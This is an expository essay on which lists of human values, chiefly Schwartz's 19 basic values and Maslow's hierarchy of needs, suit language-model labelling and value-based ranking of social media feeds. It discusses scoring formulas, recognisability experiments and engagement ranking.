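# Choosing Which Human Values to Encode in Content Ranking and Labelling Systems

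## How a list of values is turned into a ranking

Value-based ranking orders the posts in a social media feed by the human values they express, such as care for others, respect for tradition or personal success. Large platforms mostly order posts by predicting what each user will click, like, share or reply to. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have built working value-based systems, in which a language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value on a list. The user or the platform decides which values move a post up and which move it down.

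The procedure starts with a list of values, and every later step depends on what the list contains. Psychologists have compiled several such lists for purposes unrelated to feeds, and researchers who study online communities have compiled others. The lists differ in length, in their definition of a value, and in whether they describe people, nations or websites.

### What psychologists mean by a value

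In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Security, independence and kindness are examples. Someone who values security highly will care about it when choosing a job, a neighbourhood and a party to vote for. Each person holds many values and ranks some above others.

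An attitude is narrower than a value because it is an evaluation of one object. Schwartz illustrates the link with the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people expressed an attitude by saying how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Respondents who gave high priority to tradition and conformity tended to disagree. Those who gave high priority to universalism (concern for all people and for nature) or hedonism (the pursuit of pleasure) tended to agree, so two people can share an attitude because of different values.

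A preference needs no reason. A user may want more videos of trains simply because he likes trains. *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023), a survey of the psychological theories, describes values as things people cite to justify what they do. The boundary between the two is not sharp, though. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who compared national cultures, called a value a "broad tendency to prefer certain states of affairs over others", which makes a value a very general preference.

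Topics are easier to separate from values. Two posts about the same school reform can express opposing values, with one praising it for letting pupils think for themselves and the other condemning it for abandoning what parents handed down. In *Alexandria*, which describes a browser extension for re-ranking feeds, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that values make better feed controls than topics or sentiment because they are broad enough to cover diverse tastes and still practical to use. Their evidence comes from twelve interviews about value controls, with no topic controls for comparison.

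A value inventory is a fixed list of named and defined values. Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist whose work Schwartz built on, listed 36. Schwartz listed ten and later refined them into 19. Psychologists wrote these inventories mainly to find out what matters to people, but a ranking system applies them to posts. A post can only express a value, and its author may not hold that value. Value expression means the degree to which a post conveys or supports a given value, as a reader or a model judges it.

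### From the list to the feed

Platforms have long turned broad aims into rankings. In the case studies in *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a platform names an outcome as a concept, finds a metric for it, and uses the metric to adjust its recommendations. Value-based ranking follows the same process in smaller steps. The clearest accounts come from two teams that share members. Kolluri and colleagues draw on several value inventories, while Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues use Schwartz's 19 values in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026).

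The designer first chooses a limited list of values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point to a project by Sorensen and colleagues that articulated over 200,000 values, rights and duties, too many for anyone to set with individual sliders.

Each value then needs a definition that a model can apply to a post. Sometimes an existing definition needs only light editing. Kolluri and colleagues took "Caring for Others" from a study of the Chinese platform Weibo and cut the definition's reference to posts by tourism marketing organisations. They kept the rest, which says that users express concern for others' health and happiness. Other definitions add little to the value's name. In the wording that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed to participants, hedonism is defined as "Hedonism" and humility as "Being humble", so readers have to rely on what the word already means to them.

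Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, recommend starting from a concept that social scientists have already measured, turning their survey or codebook into instructions for a model, and checking the model's ratings against human ones before the ratings affect the feed. Their example prompt, which asks a model to rate a message's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3, shows why the check matters. The rating is 1 if the message contains no support for violence, partisan name-calling, emotion or exaggeration. It is 2 if there is name-calling or emotion but no support for violence, and 3 if all of these are present. A calm message that endorses violence without insults or exaggeration fits none of the three, so the model has to rate it without guidance from the prompt.

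The next step is to label the posts. A value label is the number a person or model gives to one value in one post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues send GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the post's text, images and links, two examples they coded by hand, and the definitions of all 19 values. The model returns 19 numbers between 0 and 6. They use one prompt for the whole list because Schwartz holds that the values are not independent of one another. Kolluri and colleagues use a smaller model and a shorter scale, where 0 means a value is absent, 1 weakly present and 2 strongly present. They request labels only for the values the user has switched on. *Whose Values?* (2025) documents that people who read the same post can disagree about its labels.

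Zero has two meanings in the 0-to-6 system. A post gets 0 for Tradition if it has nothing to do with tradition, and also if it attacks tradition. A user who dislikes traditional content can therefore lower the ranking of posts that praise tradition, but has no way to raise the ranking of posts that attack it.

The system also needs a weight for each value, usually between -1 and 1, which sets how far that value should raise or lower a post. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues obtained weights from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a 57-item survey of how much a person prioritises each of Schwartz's values, and from sliders that participants set. A system could also learn weights from a user's past behaviour, or a platform could fix one set for everybody. The survey and the sliders may give different weights, because what a person values can differ from what she wants to read. For example, someone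 who cares little for personal success may still want to hear about her colleagues' achievements.

With labels and weights in hand, the program multiplies each label by the weight of its value and adds up the results:

sᵢ = Σᵥ rᵢᵥ × wᵥ

Here sᵢ is the score of post i, rᵢᵥ is the label for value v in that post, and wᵥ is the weight of value v. The program sorts the posts from highest score to lowest. If two posts tie, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues keep them in their original feed order.

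Summing weighted labels has consequences that a user might not expect. If Tradition has a weight of 1 and Personal Security a weight of 0.25, a post with the maximum security label of 6 scores only 1.5 and ranks below a post with a Tradition label of 2. A post that weakly expresses five equally favoured values, at 2 each, ranks above a post that expresses only one of them, at 6. Users also cannot ask to see caring content only when the post is political. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights miss preferences about combinations, but defend them as common in industry and easy to interpret. They considered a strict order of priority, where the top value always takes precedence, and rejected it because trade-offs among all the relevant values are central to how people act in Schwartz's theory.

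Both systems also reorder only the posts that X, formerly Twitter, has already picked for the user's "For You" feed, about 70 at a time in the browser extension and up to about 270 in the experiments of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. If none of those posts expresses achievement, increasing the weight on achievement will not add one.

### Three posts under two lists

An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on the list of values. A feed contains a fundraiser for a neighbour, an announcement of a promotion and a post about a religious holiday. The user likes caring content (weight 1), mildly likes tradition (0.25) and is tired of other people's success (-0.5 on Achievement). A model labels the posts with Schwartz's values. The designer then switches to the needs described by the psychologist Abraham Maslow and transfers the user's weights to the nearest equivalents, giving 1 to belonging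 and -0.5 to esteem.

| Post | Schwartz labels (0 to 6) | Score | Maslow labels (0 to 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraiser for a neighbour | Caring 5 | 5 | Belonging 1 | 1 |
| Promotion announcement | Achievement 5, Caring 1 | -1.5 | Esteem 2 | -1 |
| Religious holiday | Tradition 6, Caring 2 | 3.5 | Belonging 2 | 2 |

The fundraiser ranks first under Schwartz's values, but the holiday post ranks first under Maslow's needs, even though the user and the posts are the same. Helping a neighbour in trouble clearly counts as caring but only partly as belonging, while a holiday that people celebrate together clearly counts as belonging. The weight on tradition is also lost because Maslow's list doesn't include tradition. Somebody had to choose belonging as the substitute for caring, and the user had no part in that choice.

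The shorter scale did not cause the reversal. Dividing the Schwartz labels by 3 and rounding reduces them to three steps, and the fundraiser still leads the holiday post by 2 to 1.5. But a shorter scale creates more ties. With these two weights and labels of 0, 1 or 2, seventy posts would have to share only seven possible scores, compared with 43 for the three weighted Schwartz values. If tied posts stay in their original order, the platform's predictions of clicks and likes still determine much of the ranking.

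### The values already in engagement ranking

Bernstein and colleagues argue that feed algorithms already embed values, so a platform cannot avoid the issue by using no list of values. Engagement ranking orders posts by predicted clicks, likes, replies, shares or viewing time, often with arithmetic much like the formula above. In the ranking code that Twitter made public, separate models predict whether the user will reply to a post, visit the author's profile, share the post or mark it as uninteresting, and whether the author will respond to the user's reply, among other things. A platform then combines such predictions into one score. Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" was a weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. Someone chose which behaviours to count and how much weight to give each, and that choice reflects an idea of what is good.

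Bernstein and colleagues find that platforms' rankings emphasise the individual user's personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. They find the same emphasis in how platforms test ranking changes, mainly by measuring how many people use the service each day or month and how often they open it. Facebook once tried ranking posts lower if its users considered them "bad for the world", but cancelled the change because people then used Facebook less.

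Platforms already do more than optimize for engagement. They survey users to catch clickbait, and they remove or demote content that breaks their rules. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that such measures are often ad hoc responses to particular failures, and that moderation concentrates on violations serious enough to remove, which leaves the ambiguous cases to the ranking.

Evidence that they cite themselves poses a harder problem for the argument. Americans value positive emotions and post more positive than negative content, yet posts full of anger, disgust or fear influence them more, and they share such posts more readily. A feed that follows behaviour may therefore not deliver much enjoyment, in which case "enjoyment" describes the designers' aim better than what users get. The values that a ranking serves can also differ from the values that its posts express, since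 a post can entertain its reader without presenting pleasure as worth pursuing. The 2023 argument mainly concerns how the systems work, while Jahanbakhsh and colleagues later labelled the posts in engagement feeds and found that they expressed hedonism and stimulation most strongly.

A ranking without a value inventory is not neutral, because it still weights clicks and replies. This supports choosing values openly, but it does not yet give designers a reason to prefer one inventory over another.

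### What to ask of a list

Coverage is the most obvious test of a list of values. A value that isn't on the list gets no label or weight, so a post that expresses only that value scores 0, the same as a post that expresses no values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask for "structural coverage", meaning that the list should span the main ways in which values differ, so that most specific values count as versions of something on it. Schwartz concedes that no one can test definitively whether a list is complete.

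A list of values may also have been designed to describe people or societies rather than posts. Steinert distinguishes personal values from cultural values, which the members of a group share and which their institutions and rituals reflect. In Schwartz's view, a society's value orientation is not located in individual minds, and researchers have to infer it from evidence such as practices, symbols and norms. Categories that work well for classifying people or societies may still work badly for classifying a short post, so anyone who borrows them should explain why they fit.

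Some lists name values without describing how they relate to one another. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle where neighbours share a motive and opposites conflict. He adds in *Understanding values* that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts and at different times. A system could use these relationships to warn a user that high weights on both tradition and novelty conflict, but the scoring formula ignores them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let participants move each slider independently, and they acknowledge that this masked some of the conflicts.

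Finally, some worthwhile values cannot be identified in a single post. Kolluri and colleagues discarded "Control over your recommender", which describes a platform, and "Diversity of Content", which only a whole feed can have. They also dropped "Personal Preferences" because the right label would depend too much on the reader. Values that pass these filters can still be hard to identify. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues label a post's text, images and links without considering its author, and they note that knowing the author can change how a reader interprets the values in a post. Praise for hard work, for example, reads differently when it comes from an employee than when it comes from the owner of the firm.

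## The case for one complete theory: Schwartz's basic values

In theory, Schwartz's inventory covers human values well and shows how they relate to one another, which is partly why Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built their ranking system on it. But Schwartz wanted to explain how people make decisions, and the evidence for his theory consists mostly of questionnaire answers, so it may describe people well and still be a poor basis for sorting posts.

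### From Rokeach's two lists to a circle

Rokeach's survey, from the 1970s, divides 36 values into 18 terminal values, the end states a person hopes to reach, and 18 instrumental values, the ways of behaving that help a person get there. Respondents rank each list separately by importance, as *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* describes, so the survey doesn't show whether someone places a particular goal above a particular way of behaving. Critics also objected that items such as "happiness" and "inner harmony" are emotional states, whereas values are supposed to be broad goals.

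Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky started from Rokeach's survey and looked at how the values relate to one another. They used a statistical technique to draw a map of the values from people's answers, and the values formed a circle. Two values are close together on the map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too.

In 1992 Schwartz divided this circle into ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) traces the ten to three requirements of human life: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. The theoretical argument for universality is that if everyone faces the same requirements, people everywhere should recognise the goals that meet them.

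Schwartz compared his circle of values to the continuum of colours and called his division of it into ten values arbitrary. The 2012 revision divided the same circle more finely, into 19 values.

| Group | Ten values (1992) | Nineteen values (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Stimulation |
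| Between openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Dominance, resources |
| Between self-enhancement and conservation | Part of power | Face (keeping up one's public image) |
| Conservation | Security | Personal security, societal security |
| Conservation | Tradition | Tradition |
| Conservation | Conformity | Rule conformity, interpersonal conformity |
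| Between conservation and self-transcendence | Part of tradition | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring, dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance |

The narrower values can reveal differences that a single score for a broad value, such as "security", would hide. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who gave high priority to the security of society tended to think that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety didn't predict this view at all. The revision also addressed a measurement problem. Questions about a broad value have to cover several different things, so the answers don't agree closely with one another.

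Of the table's four groups, openness to change lies opposite conservation on the circle, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz derived the order from whether a person can serve two values with one act. Defying an authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. He also considered whether a value concerns outcomes for oneself or for others, and whether people pursue it to grow or to protect themselves from threats.

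The circle is less exact than it looks. Schwartz and colleagues warn in a footnote that the distances between values may be unequal, so values opposite each other in the diagram may not be the ones that conflict most. They also say that the position of preserving nature is uncertain and admit that there was little prior evidence for treating dependability as a separate value.

The 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the 19 values with three items each. Each item describes what a person finds important, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, usually on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Researchers infer respondents' values from these ratings, so respondents never have to rate an abstract word like "conformity".

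### What the theory assumes and how well it travels

By Schwartz's definition, values hold across situations. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, argue that such general values are not enough to understand human decisions or to build software that acts on people's values. They propose a method called Axies, in which people and an AI system together identify the values that matter in one context.

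Social media may be a context of this kind. Thirteen people thought aloud while using the system built by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. One valued the preservation of nature but turned its slider down because she expected people on Twitter to "amplify the worst part" of the subject. She would have liked to see such posts if people there were able to understand them. Her concern for nature hadn't changed, so her example doesn't refute Schwartz, but it shows that someone can hold a stable value and still want fewer posts about it in their feed.

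The theory also makes a stronger assumption, that the same values exist in every culture and conflict in the same pattern, though people and cultures may rank them differently. In the 2012 test, answers from 6,059 people in ten countries supported all 19 values and most of the predicted order. Nearly two thirds of them were students, and the researchers recruited whoever was convenient in each country.

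Later tests are much larger. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed responses from 53,472 people to 32 language versions of a revised questionnaire. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of cultural groups, two more in most groups, and the remaining two less well. That is a strong result with so few items per value. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and found that it consistently measured all 19 values and the four groups of values.

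Other researchers have found a weaker structure with shorter questionnaires, such as the 21-item version used in the European Social Survey. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews several studies of the survey's data, in which researchers had to merge some neighbouring values and could distinguish only seven. Even for these seven, they couldn't show that equal scores in two countries mean equal priority, so comparing national averages may not be meaningful.

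This matters for a platform that sets each country's default weights from national averages, because it relies on the comparison that failed. A platform that only compares a user's values with each other doesn't need national averages. Schwartz would also expect some of the merging between neighbouring values, because neighbours on a continuum have fuzzy borders and 21 items can't cover each value in much detail. *Applying the Refined Values Theory to Past Data* (2013) returned to the 40-item version, with 7,352 respondents in 13 countries, and found several of the narrower values.

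This defence makes the theory harder to test, because the theory then accepts neighbouring values whether they merge or stay separate. A change in the order of values around the circle is a clearer problem, and Schwartz and colleagues themselves report one. In about half of the samples that answered the earlier PVQ, universalism and benevolence swapped places, so that universalism lay next to tradition and conformity. Universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence, which suggests that the four groups are more dependable than the exact order of the values inside them.

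According to de Wet (2022), Schwartz tested in 1994 whether his list left anything out, using responses from almost 26,000 people in 44 countries. He found that he could place virtually all the specific values on lists from different cultures under one of his ten types. But a value can fit under a type that doesn't describe it well, and health is an awkward case. In an older survey, the health item was far from the other security items in 45% of 255 samples, and Schwartz and colleagues concluded that health may be a value of its own whose meaning varies between cultures. Health has no separate entry among the 19 values, although people often post about illness, diets and exercise.

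Finally, the theory treats priorities as relative. If someone says that every value is very important, we still don't know which they would choose when two conflict.

### Why this theory for a feed

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give four main reasons for choosing Schwartz's list of values: it is meant to be complete, it is short enough to become a set of sliders, researchers have studied and replicated it widely, and it specifies which values conflict. They are right about its popularity, since *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, found no model of values in more common use. Researchers had also already applied Schwartz's values to texts, including news articles and arguments.

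They mention that moral foundations theory may also meet their criteria, and they accept that a general list can miss values that are specific to a culture or especially important on social media. They object to the Alexandria library, the larger collection assembled by Kolluri and colleagues, because it doesn't record which values conflict and which support each other.

Their data offer some support for the claim of coverage. Of 212,663 posts, 94.4% received a label above 0 for at least one value. But this test is easy to pass, because the model labels each post for 19 values and a label of 1 means only that the post reflects a value "a little bit". One of their sample posts reports that leading Democrats had warned Kamala Harris's team against choosing Josh Shapiro. The model gave it 1 for face and 0 for everything else. The post counts towards the 94.4%, but its labels give almost no indication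 of why anyone would want to read or avoid it.

### Recognising a feed ranked by one value

A system could label posts correctly and still rank a feed without users noticing any difference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore measured recognisability, the share of trials in which users shown two unlabelled feeds pick out the one ranked by given values.

For the single-value experiment, in March 2025, they recruited American adults with Twitter accounts through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They sampled people of different political affiliations because values vary with politics. After exclusions, 141 participants remained. Each installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" feed, and then filled in the PVQ. The program gave the participant's highest-priority value a weight of 1 and every other value a weight of 0. If no collected post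 expressed that value, the program used the next-highest value instead.

Participants then saw two feeds of twenty posts side by side. One showed the posts ranked highest for the chosen value, and the other showed the top posts in X's own order. Participants read the value's name and definition, then picked the feed they thought had more content reflecting it. Each person did this four times, each time with a different value and a new sample of posts.

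Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Fifty-two of the 141 participants chose correctly all four times; guessing would produce about nine such participants. The averages for individual values vary widely.

| Value | Trials | Recognisability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 4 | 100.0% | 100.0–100.0 |
| Rule conformity | 16 | 93.8% | 81.2–100.0 |
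| Preservation of nature | 10 | 90.0% | 60.0–100.0 |
| Caring | 39 | 89.7% | 79.5–97.4 |
| Universal concern | 55 | 89.1% | 81.8–96.4 |
| Societal security | 45 | 75.6% | 62.2–86.7 |
| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 72.6% | 63.1–81.0 |
| Stimulation | 18 | 66.7% | 44.4–88.9 |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62.0% | 50.7–73.2 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% | 23.5–70.6 |

The 100% for dominance rests on only four trials, so it means little. The paper's text gives the 100% to preservation of nature instead, but its table lists 90% for that value, and only the 90% is consistent with the overall result of 76.1%. Results for interpersonal conformity, resources and stimulation were not clearly better than guessing.

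Self-directed thoughts and self-directed actions appeared in more trials than any other values, because participants often gave them high priority. Together they account for 155 trials, more than a quarter of the total. Recognisability for self-directed actions was only 62%, so the system did rather poorly on a value that its users often prioritised.

One likely reason is that some values are hard to see in a short text. Interpersonal conformity means avoiding upsetting or harming other people. A post can praise politeness, but when an author simply avoids upsetting anyone, readers have nothing to notice. Caring is usually visible in the text. The platform's selection may matter too. If X has already filled the feed with exciting posts, ranking it by stimulation won't make it look very different.

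The experiment supports the definitions, labels and ranking together, since a failure in any of them would have pushed the results towards 50%. It offers less support for Schwartz's theory itself. Each trial used only one value, so the experiment didn't test the relations among values, and no participant saw a feed ranked by a rival list of values. Participants also weren't asked which feed they would rather read. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that recognisability doesn't capture every form of alignment, but they consider it the most direct measure of whether the system's behaviour makes sense to users.

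### Names that users can understand

Schwartz's vocabulary is part of the difficulty. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues agree that lay users won't immediately understand every value, and they reworded several names with the help of a cultural psychologist. "Face" became "Reputation", "Rule conformity" became "Lawfulness" and "Interpersonal conformity" became "Respect". They also gave each slider a pop-up definition.

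Plainer names can change the meaning. The system labels the self-enhancement group "Personal Growth". In Schwartz's theory, this group consists mainly of achievement, power over people, and wealth, and he places the last two in the half of the circle that serves self-protection. He associates growth mostly with the values of openness and self-transcendence. A user who turns up "Personal Growth" hoping to learn something may get posts about money and status.

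The meaning of caring has shifted as well. Schwartz and colleagues define it as devotion to the welfare of members of one's own group, and they treat concern for everyone else as a form of universalism. One of the two hand-coded examples in the model's instructions, a post about civilians shot while carrying white flags, is labelled 6 for caring and 5 for equality, the system's name for universal concern. Most English speakers would probably call that post caring, so the label may help users recognise the feed. But the example can also lead the model to give high caring labels to posts about strangers, which would make Schwartz's distinction between the two values hard to find in the labels.

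The system therefore sometimes can't be both easy to understand and faithful to the theory. Decades of research with the PVQ support the values as Schwartz defined them, but that research doesn't necessarily apply to a slider with a friendlier name and a looser definition.

### Several values at once

In July 2025, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited another American sample for the slider experiment, and 250 participants remained after attention checks. Participants set the weights themselves and watched their feed change as they did. The researchers randomly assigned them a limit of one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. Each participant then tried four times, with new posts, to tell the feed ranked by their weights from the one ranked by X.

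Participants who changed exactly one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one and 63.4% overall. Guessing would give 50%. Recognisability didn't fall steadily as people moved more sliders. The difference between one slider and several was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their main test, which used the number of sliders, had shown no significant effect (p = 0.14).

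Even with one slider, the result was below the 76.1% of the single-value experiment. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out that participants could now lower a value as well as raise it, and could choose how strongly. The option to lower a value probably mattered. Most posts have a label of 0 for any given value, so if a user sets Tradition to -1, most posts tie at 0 and stay in X's order. The feed then looks like the original with a few posts missing, which leaves little to recognise. The choice of strength can't have mattered when only one slider moved, because any positive weight on a single value puts the posts in the same order.

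Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the drop with several values occurred because participants had to keep more concepts in mind at once. A smaller follow-up with 69 participants casts some doubt on this. It replaced X's ranking with a random shuffle of the same posts. People with one slider succeeded in 71.1% of trials, and people with all 19 succeeded in 69.4%. If mental effort were the main problem, people with 19 sliders should have struggled here too. The researchers think X's ranking may already contain some of what users value, which would make X's feed harder to distinguish from one ranked by their chosen values. With so few participants, neither explanation is secure.

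Participants did not find the larger sets of sliders significantly more complex to use. Some of those with a limit wanted more sliders, and one wrote that "it was difficult to have to choose only two". Some of those with all 19 felt overwhelmed, and 19 is a long list for a settings page, even if it may be short for a theory that aims to be complete.

### What engagement feeds express

The slider experiment also produced a measurement of the values in ordinary feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues calculated the strength of each value by adding up its labels across the feed and giving posts near the top more influence:

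strength = Σᵢ rᵢ / log₂(i + 2)

Here rᵢ is the value's label in post i, and i is 0 for the top post. The top post counts in full, the second at about 63% and the third at half. The maximum for a feed of twenty posts is about 42, reached only if every post is labelled 6 for that value.

Hedonism had the highest strength, at 8.86, followed by stimulation at 7.13. Values with a personal focus averaged 4.14, and values with a social focus, such as caring and universal concern, averaged 1.55. These figures fit the argument by Bernstein and colleagues that engagement ranking favours enjoyment and other individual values. They are modest in absolute terms, since a strength of 8.86 corresponds to a feed in which every post has a hedonism label of about 1.3 out of 6.

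The study also can't show how much of the pattern comes from engagement ranking, because all its posts came from the "For You" feed. People may simply write more posts about pleasure and excitement than about duty. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare the feed with the posts that X could have shown but didn't.

When participants applied their own weights, the feeds changed a great deal. The researchers compared the two orders with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of posts:

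τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and -1 means one is the reverse of the other. The mean was 0.06, and individual feeds ranged from -0.57 to 0.67. If there are no ties, 0.06 means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 53 of every 100 pairs, hardly more than the 50 expected by chance.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values that users want to see. The low tau shows that value ranking changes the order substantially, but not that it improves it, because a random shuffle would also have a tau near 0. The better evidence is that users chose the weights themselves and could often recognise the result. Their weights also matched their PVQ answers, though only moderately.

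On average, all four groups of values were stronger in the new feeds. Self-transcendence rose by 4.47 and openness to change by 3.83. These groups are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, so the theory would predict that they rise together. Their opposites, self-enhancement and conservation, also rose, but only by about 1.3 each. Ranking by values favours posts that express a lot of values, and those posts often express some that the user didn't ask for.

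### The circle does not enter the ranking

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose Schwartz partly because he states which values conflict, but their additive formula doesn't use those conflicts. Rearranging the 19 values at random around the circle wouldn't change any post's score. They also don't tell the language model which values are opposites. When ranking posts, the system uses Schwartz's theory as a plain list, which is what the researchers criticise in Alexandria.

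The weights can still reflect the oppositions in the circle. In an example from the paper, a user, Jeanne, gives 1 to the self-transcendence values and -1 to the self-enhancement values opposite them. But someone has to enter the negative weights. If a user sets only Tradition to 1, a post that strongly praises independent thinking still scores 0.

A designer could build the circle into the formula by letting each weight spread to other values:

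w′ᵤ = Σᵥ cos(θᵤ − θᵥ) × wᵥ

In this formula, θ is a value's angle on the circle and w′ᵤ is the adjusted weight of value u. The cosine is close to 1 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and -1 for opposites. Suppose the 19 values are evenly spaced and the user sets Tradition to 1. Societal security, which is next to Tradition, then receives a weight of about 0.95. Self-directed thoughts, which is almost directly opposite, receives about -0.99, and the post about independent thinking drops to the bottom of the feed.

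That rule would follow the theory more closely but probably serve users worse. Someone who likes both traditional and independent-minded posts might set both sliders to 1. The two weights would then almost cancel, leaving each value with a weight of about 0.01. The even spacing is also a guess, given the warning by Schwartz and colleagues about distances on the circle.

Schwartz's conflicts arise when a person has to choose one act over another, but a feed has room for many posts, and a single post can express opposing values. In one of the paper's labelled examples, a former Amazon vice president describes how he won his promotions. The model gave the post 6 for achievement and 2 for humility, which lie on opposite sides of the circle. Leaving the conflicts out of the formula may well be right, but if so, the conflicts are a weaker reason to prefer Schwartz's list to one that has no circle.

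The formula also departs from the idea that priorities are relative. A user who sets all 19 sliders to 1 has no priorities in Schwartz's terms, but the formula still reorders the feed. Each post's score becomes the sum of its labels, so the posts that express the most values rise to the top. A designer could prevent this by subtracting the user's average weight from each weight before ranking. All 19 weights would then become 0, every post would tie, and the feed would keep its original order.

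Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose more complex formulas, though they expect these to be harder to govern. They also propose changes to the controls, such as grouping values that people often want together, or letting users join values with "and" and "or". A user could then ask for posts that express both achievement and humility. The additive score can't represent that request because a high label for one value can make up for the absence of the other.

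## Maslow's hierarchy of needs as a set of labels

Maslow's theory describes which needs come first, unlike Schwartz's, which describes conflicts between values. Maslow's list is also much shorter, with five needs originally and eight in a later version. These needs are things people lack, so they don't directly describe what a post contains, as a label must, though a short list with built-in priorities could be convenient for a ranking system.

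### What Maslow claimed

Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, listed five basic needs:

- Physiological needs, such as food, water and sleep.
- Safety, which includes protection from illness and violence but also an orderly, predictable life.
- Love, which means giving and receiving affection and having a place in a group.
- Esteem, which combines self-respect with recognition from other people.
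- Self-actualization, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming.

Maslow ordered the needs by what he called prepotency. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will probably want food most. Hunger takes over that person's attention, memory and plans, and interests such as poetry or history drop away. Once the person reliably has enough to eat, hunger stops motivating them and the need for safety emerges. The needs for love, esteem and self-actualization then emerge in the same way.

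Maslow's 1943 version of the hierarchy is less rigid than the staircase it is often remembered as. He described seven kinds of exception, including people who put self-esteem before love, artists who create despite deprivation, and martyrs who give up everything for an ideal. He also denied that one need must be fully met before the next appears, and illustrated this with invented figures for an average citizen, who might be 85% satisfied in physiological needs, 70% in safety, 50% in love, 40% in esteem and 10% in self-actualization. The order applies to what people want, which they don't always act on, and a single act such as eating usually serves several needs.

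According to *A Tutorial of Cyber-Syndrome viewed from Cyber-Physical-Social-Thinking Space* (2021), the list grew to eight about twenty years later, when cognitive, aesthetic and transcendence needs were added. The cognitive needs weren't entirely new, since Maslow had already tentatively proposed a basic desire to know and to understand. Kolluri and colleagues, who included Maslow's needs in Alexandria, define transcendence as "Helping others achieve self-actualization".

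### Why a designer might prefer needs

Maslow's eight categories are easier to show on a settings page than Schwartz's 19, and most of their names are ordinary words. People also have a fairly clear idea of what a basic need is. In *The typicality effect in basic needs*, participants from a nationally representative sample judged water, food, air and shelter to be better examples than entertainment, art or religion. This helps users understand the lower categories, but entertainment and art fill a large part of most feeds, and users may not think to look for them under "needs".

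The more serious argument concerns welfare. In Maslow's example, a person who wants an ice cream cone may be indirectly expressing a desire for love, or may just want to cool his mouth. He argued that frustrating a trivial desire does no harm, but frustrating a basic need can make a person ill. A click on a post records only the surface desire. A system that could identify the need behind it could better estimate what mattered to the user.

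Researchers have wanted recommenders to meet people's needs for some time. *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2* (2009) proposed systems that would notice signs of coming discontent and, at their most ambitious, satisfy a need before the person felt it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) includes recognition in its list of values, on the grounds that esteem depends partly on validation from others. Its example is LinkedIn's "Celebrate" button, which lets other users meet a person's need for esteem without any post having to be about esteem.

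However, the welfare argument fits badly with sliders. Maslow thought basic needs are more often unconscious than conscious, and a slider can only record what the user consciously wants. A designer who accepts the argument therefore has to infer users' needs from something other than sliders.

### Systems that infer or label needs

*Open-Set Living Need Prediction with Large Language Models* (Lan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes PIGEON, a system of this kind developed for Meituan, a Chinese platform that sells meals, groceries, cinema tickets and other local services. PIGEON retrieves the user's past purchases in similar situations and those of similar users. A language model then uses these records, the time and the type of place to predict, in its own words, what the user needs.

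The model's first guesses were sometimes too specific ("eating a McDonald's burger") or described something that Meituan couldn't provide ("writing emails"). Lan and colleagues therefore had the model combine a list of Meituan's services with Maslow's hierarchy into a three-tier framework of needs. The model revises each guess to fit this framework, and another model finds services that match the revised guess.

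The researchers tested PIGEON on purchase records from Beijing and Shanghai. Their main measure was the share of purchased services that appeared among the system's first ten suggestions.

| Version | Beijing | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| Without the revision step | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| Without purchase records | 2.8% | 2.7% |
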